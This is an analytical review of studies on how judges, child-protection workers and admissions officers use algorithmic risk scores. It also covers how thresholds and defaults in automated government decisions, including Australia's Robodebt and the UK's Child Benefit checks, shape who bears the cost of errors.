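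Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, although some judges may have followed the advice for White defendants and overridden it for Black ones. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the advice in general. Fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in over half of Kentucky's counties, while more than 30% are in a handful. Once the analysis allows each judge to respond differently, the racial difference shrinks from 8.0 points to 1.7 and is no longer statistically significant.

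It is unclear why these judges responded less. Albright suggests that the advice may provide less political cover in racially mixed places, where the public may be less forgiving of leniency. Judges' experience, elections and local crime rates do not explain the pattern, but it is no longer statistically significant when she also accounts for county population and whether the county is rural. With only 94 judges in that analysis, race is hard to separate from other differences between Louisville and a small mountain county.

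### Advice as a reference point

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model decision-makers who treat a recommended action as a reference point. They compare how things turn out with what would have happened if they had followed the advice, and a mistake is worse for them if they made it by departing from that advice. This could be because of audits and public criticism, or because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

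Let c₁ be the cost of a needless detention, c₂ the cost of a bad release, and Δ the extra cost to the judge of a bad release when the advice was to detain. Given that advice, she detains anyone whose risk she puts above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

With costs of 2 and 3, the cut-off is 40% if there is no extra cost and 33% if Δ is 1, as in the bail example. When the advice is to release, the model instead adds a cost Δ′ to needless detention, which raises the cut-off above 40%, to (c₁ + Δ′) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ′).

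This second expression fits Kentucky rather badly. A needless detention, like a needlessly refused loan, seldom comes to light, so a judge has little reason to fear blame for one. In Albright's version, which is more plausible for bail, a recommendation to release reduces the blame for a bad release. If that lowered c₂ from 3 to 2 in the judge's mind, her cut-off would rise from 40% to 50%.

In the model, the judge and the algorithm each have information the other lacks. The judge may learn something from a defendant's answers in court, and the algorithm can find patterns in thousands of past cases. If the judge is afraid to depart from the algorithm's advice, she wastes what she knows, and McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the advice can then be worse than no advice.

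A judge who is too afraid of blame to overrule an algorithm's advice to detain can still make better decisions than she would with no advice. In the paper's simplest example, the judge and the algorithm each see a number between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and the defendant causes trouble if the numbers add up to at least 1. Detaining a defendant who would not cause trouble counts as a loss of 2, and releasing one who would counts as a loss of 3. A judge acting alone has an average loss of 0.60 per case. If the algorithm advises detention whenever its number exceeds one half, her loss falls to 0.30 if she uses the advice well, and to 0.40 if she never overrules advice to detain.

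### Designing the advice

McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that if people are too reluctant to depart from one kind of advice, the algorithm should give that advice less often. They add that the best advice on whether to detain a defendant may differ from the decision the algorithm would make alone, because the judge will respond to the advice using her own information and fears. They also suggest a third option, "don't know", for cases where the algorithm's prediction is uncertain. The judge then learns that the case is borderline and can use her own judgement without contradicting a recommendation. If staff see only a score but treat a high one as advice, the designer might withhold some borderline scores.

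Kentucky's law partly resembled this design, since it recommended release for some defendants and made no recommendation for the rest. Decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed, although judges could have taken the lack of a recommendation as a hint to be harsh.

The theory has practical limits. To adjust the advice correctly, a designer has to know how much staff fear departing from it, and the proof that the adjustment helps covers only fairly small fears. The basic model also assumes that, without advice, a judge weighs mistakes as society would. If fear of blame already makes judges too harsh, advice to release could bring their decisions closer to what the public wants. Somebody would then have to decide what the public wants, which is part of the dispute over where to put a cut-off.

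### Whether scores change the idea of punishment

The studies so far take the aims of a decision as given and examine how people balance them. In *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, Pruss argues that scores can also change how people think about those aims, an effect she calls *domain distortion*. She focuses on sentencing, where some US courts give judges a score for the chance that a convicted person will be arrested again. She argues that the effect would remain even if the scores were free of racial bias.

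Pruss argues that using an algorithm to make sentencing consistent presupposes legal formalism, because the algorithm gives the same recommendation for the same inputs, however much the world has changed. Formalists hold that the law contains one correct answer to each case, which a judge can derive from the text and earlier rulings. Legal realists disagree, arguing that judging always requires interpretation and depends on context.

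This seems too strong. A judge who sees a predicted 60% chance of rearrest still has to decide what the law means and how long the sentence should be. Her objection applies better to a rule that converts scores into sentences. Pruss accepts that the effect depends on how much judges rely on the score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a COMPAS score because it was not the sole basis for the sentence, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. His assurance is weak evidence if judges are as unaware of a score's influence as Green and Chen's participants seemed to be.

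Pruss's other argument concerns whether a sentence should be what the offender deserves for what he did (the retributive view) or should prevent future crimes (the crime-control view). COMPAS uses information about people's education and family relationships, which has little to do with what they deserve. She argues that a court that bases sentences on such information has adopted the crime-control view, whether or not it meant to.

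This argument is more convincing, but it doesn't show that scores introduced the crime-control view. Pruss acknowledges that judges already considered the risk of reoffending, relying on clinical opinion. A judge could also believe that desert sets the limits of a sentence and use the score only to choose within them. Federal sentencing guidelines raise a further difficulty for her separate claim about formalism, because their table of 258 boxes is at least as mechanical as a score. Pruss replies that the guidelines stay within sentencing, whereas a score brings a prediction of future guilt into it. But this reply relies on her argument about purpose, so it does little to support the claim about formalism.

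After the bail task, Green and Chen asked participants how much a judge should value incapacitation, freedom, deterrence and rehabilitation. Those who had seen the score gave incapacitation 29.9 points out of 100, and the others gave it 30.9, a difference well within chance. The score did not noticeably change what laypeople said the decision was for, even as their decisions came to depend more on risk. But participants had used the score for only a few minutes, and bail is supposed to depend on future risk anyway, so this hardly tests a claim about sentencing. A better test would follow courts that adopt scores at different times and compare the reasons judges give for their sentences before and after.

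## How far judges, caseworkers and admissions staff follow scores

Laypeople in Green and Chen's experiment gave risk more importance when they saw a score, and Kentucky's judges became much more lenient when the state advised them to be. Neither study shows whether professionals make better decisions when they depart from a score.

To measure how far staff follow a score, researchers have to compare their decisions with decisions on similar cases where no score was available. How often staff agree with the score is a poor measure, because they might have made the same decisions without it. If a tool recommends releasing 70 of 100 defendants, for example, and a judge would have released the same 70 anyway, she agrees with every recommendation but the tool has not changed her decisions. To find out whether the tool helped, researchers also need to know what happened to people afterwards.

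### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to sentence people convicted of nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The state wanted to divert many low-scoring nonviolent offenders from jail and prison, so its sentencing guidelines recommended diversion for those who scored below a cut-off, but judges still made the final decision.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders just above and just below the cut-off for diversion. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore responded to the advice, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it covered.

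The researchers also compared how sentences changed for defendants who were eligible for a score and those who were not. Judges imprisoned about as many nonviolent offenders as before, but they seem to have sent fewer low-scoring people to prison and more high-scoring ones. This shift should have reduced crime if the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier simulated letting an algorithm decide whom to detain before trial, and their results suggested that it could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. Virginia's judges, however, could disagree with the algorithm they used.

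Judges disagreed with the scores most systematically about young people. Young offenders reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame for what they do. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', and their sentences rose by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had always followed the recommendations.

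This leniency may have been deliberate. A judge may know that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment, so reoffending alone would not show that she is a bad forecaster. In simulations for the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

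Judges also departed from the scores in ways that are harder to defend. They were more likely to be lenient to White defendants than to Black defendants with the same high scores. Statewide, racial disparities did not change detectably, although the estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores.

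Leniency towards the young may not be the only reason crime did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether prison had made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. They also built their own predictive model, which explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending even under ideal conditions. Both scores could still sort many defendants by risk, but perhaps judges already knew most of the information in the scores. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

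### A randomised trial of bail scores

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors to score defendants before trial. In the first randomised field trial of such a tool in court, judges received the PSA in some cases and not in others. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judicial decisions, reports that judges followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time when they received it. Yet they made about as many errors of each kind, measured against reoffending, as they did without it, and this held across gender and race. They would probably have made many of the same decisions without the PSA.

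The trial had a sample of 1,891, and the main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases. If the two groups were of equal size, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The trial is good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a change of two or three points. The first published analysis also covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?*, a study of child protection.

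Following the PSA more closely might have made decisions worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues later compared the judge's unaided decisions with the PSA's recommendations. The recommendations had a higher overall error rate, and following them would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often.

Judges also differ in how well they use their discretion. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely than the others to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or certain violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which predict misconduct poorly. This suggests that discretion helps when a judge knows which extra facts matter, but 62 judges are too few to be sure.

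### Whether hotline workers noticed wrong scores

People who follow automated advice despite contrary information show *automation bias*. They may fail to act because a system raised no alarm (an error of omission), or act because it raised a false one (an error of commission). Researchers can rarely test for this bias in child protection, because giving workers wrong scores on purpose would be unethical. However, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did give workers wrong scores.

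The county's hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on how likely a child is to later enter care or be the subject of another report. If the score for entering care is 18 or more, the tool flags the report, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. For some time, the fault caused database queries to return zeros instead of the true figures, so some reports got the wrong score.

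*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova) compared 12,680 reports from before the tool was introduced with 10,946 from afterwards. It left out reports that the law required the county to investigate. Among reports that qualified for a flag, workers investigated 65% before the tool and 77% afterwards. Among the rest, the rate fell from 61% to 49%. Workers agreed with most of the flags, but they would have investigated most of those families without the tool.

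The researchers then compared reports for which the tool should have shown the same score. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If workers had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated fewer of the reports scored too low. Among investigated reports, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an earlier case were nearly three times as high for those scored too low as for those scored correctly. Workers had evidently noticed danger that the displayed scores understated.

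However, the fault did not affect reports at random, and those with understated scores seem to have already been riskier. Workers might have investigated even more of them if the scores had been correct. The result is strong evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but we cannot tell from it how fully they made up for the error.

Workers may have found it harder to disregard the tool's false alarms. They investigated more of the reports that it had flagged by mistake, and those investigations led to services less often. This pattern is consistent with automation bias, but it rests on only 41 reports and did not meet the study's standard for statistical significance.

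Workers' decisions also produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have produced alone. The last row of the table assumes that the tool selected the highest-scoring reports for investigation and that the total number of investigations stayed the same.

| Who decides | Reports involving Black children investigated | Other reports investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
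| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Fogliato and colleagues found that workers responded to the score the same way whatever the child's race. The smaller gap came from the other information they considered. A smaller gap does not prove the decisions were better, since that depends on which children were in danger, and the county learns little about families it does not visit.

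### A trial that counted injured children

Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. From November 2020 to March 2022, they ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 of a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. Using the score was voluntary, and the teams' notes show that they used it in at least 73% of cases.

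| Outcome after the report | Effect of access to the score | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injury | −21% | 0.068 |
| Child among the 1% with the highest index | −60% | 0.004 |

The teams investigated about as many families as before, so they seem to have protected children by choosing better which families to visit. The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The index's confidence interval nearly reaches zero, and the interval for injuries includes zero. The researchers registered the kinds of hospital visit in advance, but not the way they combined them into the index or the comparison of the worst 1%. Still, all six kinds of visit became less common, and other ways of combining them gave similar results.

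The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. The score predicts which children are at risk, but a team also has to consider whether another visit would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. Grimon and Mills analysed the teams' notes and suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed at home. If so, the score helped by freeing workers to think about facts it did not include. Virginia's judges, by contrast, moved their decisions towards the scores, with no detectable benefit to public safety.

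Workers and the algorithm seem to have corrected each other for different groups of children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children in the lower half of the risk range. With the score, they investigated the two groups at similar rates, and the researchers detected no increase in harm to low-scoring Black children. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of this correction is very uncertain.

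Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have subjected Hispanic and low-income children to disproportionate investigation, which workers avoided by using their discretion. This estimate comes from simulations, because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone. In the trial itself, gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were smaller when teams had the score, but these reductions could be due to chance. Earlier drafts reported them as highly statistically significant because of a calculation error, which the researchers have since corrected.

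### Two scores for the same applicant

A developer makes many choices that have nothing to do with the person being scored, such as how many years of past cases to train a model on. Two reasonable choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Whether a university admits an applicant can therefore depend on a developer's arbitrary choice.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens at a highly selective US university. They trained one model on a single year of past admissions decisions and another on two years. In tests, the models ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 86.9% and 87.8% of the time. But when each model sorted 19,545 new applicants into ten bands, the two models put 73.2% of them in different bands, about two bands apart on average.

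For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Neither model was clearly better, so they could vary the score without knowingly giving anyone a worse assessment. Because everything else in the file stayed the same, any systematic difference in admissions must come from the choice of model.

When the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose higher score was displayed and 4.0% of those whose lower score was displayed. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and larger disagreements did not consistently have larger effects. But the confidence interval extends to about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect on the typical applicant, but the effect could still be big enough for some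 applicants to care about.

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores influenced decisions. But the models were trained to predict whom the university would admit, so their scores would track its decisions even if nobody looked at them. The experiment cannot show whether officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. It also cannot show how the scores affected admissions overall, because every applicant had one. If both models undervalued the same kind of applicant, switching between them would not reveal it.

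### Whether professionals rely on scores too much

After reviewing the research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the effects of risk tools are "at most, very modest" and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite the PSA trial's null result, frequent overrides and the declining influence of Virginia's scores.

This seems fair as a description of average results, but averages can hide large changes for individuals. In Virginia, the total number of people imprisoned hardly changed, while people near the cut-off received noticeably different sentences. The review also does not cite Albright's Kentucky study, which found a large effect. And it describes the combined result of 22 observational studies as small, although tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If 40% of defendants would otherwise have gone to jail, that would bring the rate down to about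 30%. The better reason to discount this figure is that over half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The evidence that judges do not over-rely on tools is weaker still, because a judge who often overrides a tool may still follow it when it is wrong. Testing for over-reliance requires cases in which the advice was mistaken. Allegheny County has such cases, and so does Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Bushway and colleagues found that Maryland judges became more lenient when an error lowered the recommendation for a violent offence, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. People rather than a scoring tool made these errors, but the finding shows that professionals sometimes follow wrong advice.

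There are clearer examples of automation bias in other occupations. Pilots in highly automated cockpits are prone to rely on automated cues when they should be looking for information themselves. But at Georgia State University, where an algorithm alerts advisers to students who may need help, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly used other information to target about two-thirds of their interventions. Nobody has established that automation bias is common among professionals who use risk scores.

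### Workload, blame and the effort of an override

Researchers have suggested several reasons why staff follow scores in some places more than in others. Most of these are after-the-fact interpretations of results. The table shows how far each study tested them.

| Possible explanation | Setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workers could check the original records | Allegheny | Not tested |
| An override needed a supervisor's approval | Allegheny | A comparison involving 41 wrongly flagged reports |
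| The score saved effort in difficult cases | Colorado | Larger benefits in complex cases, which were not assigned at random |
| A low score protected judges from blame | Virginia | Interviews with judges |
| Staff treated the score as a rough guide | University admissions | Not tested |

Earlier research suggests that people rely more on automated advice when they are short of time or the task is complicated. Colorado's teams had only minutes for each family, and the university's admissions officers faced a growing number of applications, yet neither group deferred to the scores. This is some evidence against workload being the main reason people follow scores. But both groups had experience and plenty of other information, which may have outweighed the pressure.

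Staff may also ignore a score because they do not understand it. *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018), by the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their risk tool. Nobody has tested whether the other judges used it less.

Virginia's use of risk scores for sex offenders suggests that concern about blame affects how judges respond to scores. The guidelines used the scores only to permit longer sentences for people at high risk, yet average sentences fell after the state introduced them. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. A low score may have protected judges from blame for a lenient sentence, much as Albright suggests for Kentucky, but Stevenson and Doleac did not test this directly.

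Stevenson and Doleac expect risk scores to be a poor tool for reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the advice. Kentucky counts against this view, because judges there only had to give a brief reason and still changed many decisions. A small obstacle may be enough when staff already have a motive to agree. In Allegheny, having to get a supervisor's approval pushed workers towards investigating, which is also the safer choice for anyone afraid of missing an abused child. The 41 wrongly flagged reports therefore cannot show whether workers wanted to avoid seeking approval or being blamed.

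## Thresholds, defaults and decisions made without a person

In Allegheny County, somebody read each flagged report, although a hotline worker needed a supervisor's approval to close one. With an automation rule, the software acts before anyone reads the case. The organisation decides in advance what triggers an action, what the action is, and what happens if the person affected doesn't respond.

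Software often acts on a case because a score is above a threshold. It can also act on a mismatch between two sets of records, as when an employer reports more income for someone than she declared to the benefits office. The software might then send her a letter, stop her payments or record a debt. Any rule will sometimes do this to the wrong person. The rule's design affects how often that happens, who has to correct the mistake, and who bears the loss if nobody does.

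### The costs behind a threshold

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a benefits agency has overpaid a claimant. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, which means demanding money from someone who owes nothing. Let C_M be the cost of a missed case, which means leaving a real overpayment alone. If the agency acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

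p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The judge in the bail example followed this rule when a C_F of 2 and a C_M of 3 gave her a threshold of 40%. An outsider can also use the rule in reverse, to work out the ratio of C_M to C_F that would justify a given threshold. At a threshold of 10%, C_M must be nine times C_F, so the agency is treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

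| Threshold | False alarms that are as bad as one missed case |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |

These ratios hold only if the probabilities are calibrated and the action works. Calibrated means that about 10% of the people to whom the model gives a 10% risk were overpaid. If the true figure is 5%, the agency is in effect using a 5% threshold, and the ratio is 19 instead of 9. If the agency recovers only half of what it is owed, a missed case has to be 18 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the 10% threshold.

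The formula also assumes that each kind of mistake does the same amount of harm to everyone. A wrongful demand for A$500 can annoy one household and make another miss a rent payment. If it does three times as much harm to the second household, and a missed case still counts as nine, the right threshold for that household is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. An agency that uses 10% for everybody has in effect decided to ignore this difference.

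Finally, the threshold may depend only on how many cases the agency has the staff to review, and not on costs, as with the school that had 50 tutoring places.

### What happens when nobody replies

Many rules set a deadline for the person affected to reply. The default, which is what happens if she misses it, can matter more than the threshold.

Suppose an agency writes to 100 people, of whom 30 were overpaid and 70 were not. In each group 40% reply, and the agency settles their cases correctly. Of the 60 who don't reply, 18 owe money and 42 don't. Treating silence as a debt wrongly charges 42 people, while closing the cases charges nobody wrongly but misses 18 overpayments. The people and the data are the same under both defaults. By the formula above, treating silence as a debt makes sense only if a missed overpayment is more than 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful debt. The agency could also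 have staff investigate the 60 cases at taxpayers' expense.

Silence might be some evidence of a debt, since people who owe money have a reason to avoid the subject. But people also fail to reply because they have moved, are ill, or don't understand the letter. If a system penalises silence by default, most of the people it wrongly penalises will be in these groups.

The effort of appealing can hide a rule's mistakes. Someone who would need two days to track down old payslips might reasonably pay a wrongful debt of A$150, and the agency would record a successful recovery. If the agency judged accuracy by the number of appeals, it would overestimate the rule's accuracy, and it could improve the figure by making appeals harder.

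### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined a weak trigger with a harsh default. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, says it began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on the scheme in 2023, and the account below follows the commission's overview as reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

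The Department of Human Services had long compared the income that people on benefits declared with what their employers told the tax office. Staff used to review about 20,000 of the most likely overpayments a year. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. This limited capacity had the effect of a high threshold, because the department did not pursue weaker cases. Robodebt removed the limit. The department identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week.

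Each notice gave an income figure and a period of employment, and told the recipient to go online and explain any discrepancy. The department deliberately left out the phone number of its compliance division so that people would have to use the website. Recipients had to show what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's site had advised them to keep payslips for only six months and some of their employers had gone out of business.

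If someone did not reply or could not explain the discrepancy, the system used *income averaging*, which divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half, truthfully declaring no income. If her employer had reported only the annual total of A$26,000, averaging would assign her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, and she would appear to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. The law based her entitlement on what she actually earned each fortnight, so that people would get help when they had no work.

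The system then recorded a debt and could add a 10% penalty. The department took the money from people's current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors. Replying did not always protect people, because some confirmed the correct annual figure online and the system averaged it without having warned them that it would.

In the pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that most cases would end in averaging. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

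### What the department counted

The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The forecast depended on keeping staff out of the process, and the department designed the letters and the website to do that.

It put much less effort into finding out whether the debts were real. It launched the online system without properly evaluating the pilots, and postponed testing the screens with users until the following year. It consulted no outside groups about the likely effects on people receiving welfare. Even the scheme's financial case had a large gap, because nobody knows how many of the debts would have been too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

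MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither* blames automation's general tendency to put efficiency ahead of values that are harder to quantify, such as fairness and compassion. It suggests that a pilot and regular checks on random cases would have exposed the problem. But the department did run pilots, which revealed the low response rate. Government lawyers had also advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Better measurement would have helped, but officials already had good reasons to stop and went ahead anyway.

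### How it ended, and what officials have established

Some people appealed to a tribunal, whose members repeatedly held that averaging income could not alone prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people had little chance of learning about them.

Two cases in the Federal Court forced a change. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence, and the court made a declaration to that effect when the second case settled. In November, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and it announced refunds the following year.

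According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The court approved up to A$475 million in new compensation, on top of A$112 million from an earlier settlement. Not responding still has consequences, because people had to register to take part, and any money left in the compensation fund will go back to the government.

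It is fairly well established that the scheme was unlawful, but responsibility for it is more complicated. The Royal Commission found that the proposal put to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. It referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading officials in another department in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. The anti-corruption commission applied the civil standard of proof and concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove criminal offences.

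The people suing the government also alleged misfeasance in public office, which would have required them to prove that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The judge called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration", but the parties settled the misfeasance claim without a trial, so it remains unproven.

### Britain's Child Benefit checks

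The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), made some of the same mistakes in 2025. Between August and October, it opened 23,794 enquiries into Child Benefit recipients who seemed, from Home Office travel records, to have left the country for good. The figure comes from *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the government's independent auditor.

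Parents formally have to reconfirm that they qualify only when a child reaches 16, and the National Audit Office explains that HMRC's existing checks did not reliably find families who had moved abroad. HMRC tested the travel records in a 2024 pilot and confirmed that 54% of the matches it investigated were ineligible.

For the full rollout, HMRC dropped an early check of payroll tax records, which would have shown that many of the parents were working in Britain. It also suspended payments at once, without telling families first, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. An internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* justified suspending first as a way to protect public money and prompt people to get in touch. Under Robodebt, people were given a debt if they didn't respond, whereas HMRC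 stopped the money before families had a chance to respond.

The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes a father who took his family to Vienna for five days, flying from Heathrow and back. HMRC told him it had no record of his return, stopped his payments, and asked him to complete a 12-page form. Families from Northern Ireland who flew home through Dublin had similar trouble.

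By the end of December, HMRC had resumed payments in 17,048 cases, or 71%, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The audit found that 38% of the matches investigated in the rollout were ineligible. These figures can't be parts of one total because they add up to more than 100%. HMRC may have resumed some payments before it finished investigating, or the two figures may count different cases. By either figure, the rollout was much less accurate than the pilot.

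The threshold formula can be applied roughly here by assuming that 38% of matches were ineligible, the rest were eligible, and HMRC could not tell them apart. Stopping every payment then made sense only if missing one ineligible claim was at least 1.6 times as bad as cutting off one eligible family. HMRC could have written first and waited for an answer, so suspending at once saved only a few weeks' benefit for each ineligible family. Some people might accept the ratio if a missed claim meant years of wrongful payments, but it is much harder to argue that this smaller saving outweighed the harm to eligible families.

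HMRC does not dispute the main error. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) acknowledged that dropping the payroll check had wrongly brought some people into the exercise. He said HMRC had restored the check, applied it to earlier cases, and stopped suspending payments at the outset. HMRC's chief executive also apologised, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. But wrongly flagged families still have to prove that they qualify, and The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* notes that payroll records don't cover parents who are self-employed or living on benefits.

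As in Australia, officials forecast the savings from the start. HMRC expected to save £366 million over five years, with a return of £14 for every £1 spent. The National Audit Office reports estimated savings of £60 million from the first rollout, against an initial assumption of £128 million for the year. HMRC also had to handle more than 22,500 calls. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC did not consider the impact on claimants. The 14-to-1 return therefore presumably leaves out the hours families spent on forms and the weeks they went without the money.

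The British scheme was far smaller than Robodebt, and HMRC changed its approach within months. It also used the travel records to look for people who had really left, whereas Robodebt's averaging could produce a debt even when both sets of figures were accurate.

### When a score counts as a decision

Robodebt and the Child Benefit checks plainly involved automated action. It is harder to say who has decided when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the EU's highest court first interpreted Article 22 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

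*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

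The court held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated. As for its effects, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

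The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything, and the bank could not give her one, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. The German court doubted that national law authorised the scoring, because it regulated how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

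The court later held, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

Under the test in the SCHUFA case, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only evidence at another. It doesn't matter whether staff follow the score because they find it accurate or because it gives them the sort of reputational cover that may have influenced Kentucky's judges. A high refusal rate does not by itself prove reliance, and the ruling gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A bank could also weaken the protection by having staff consider a few other facts, although applicants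 would gain something if staff really considered them.

### The case for rules

There are still good reasons not to have officials decide every case by hand. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* explains that bureaucracies adopted formal rules partly because individual officials were inconsistent. Two people with identical circumstances could get different answers because they saw different officials, or the same official on different days. Under a fixed rule, they get the same answer, and people who know the rule can plan accordingly.

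Rules are also fast, which can help the people affected. Kentucky's automatic release programme reduced time in detention because low-level defendants no longer had to wait for a judge. An eligible family would presumably prefer a benefit that arrives automatically to one that depends on an interview in six weeks.

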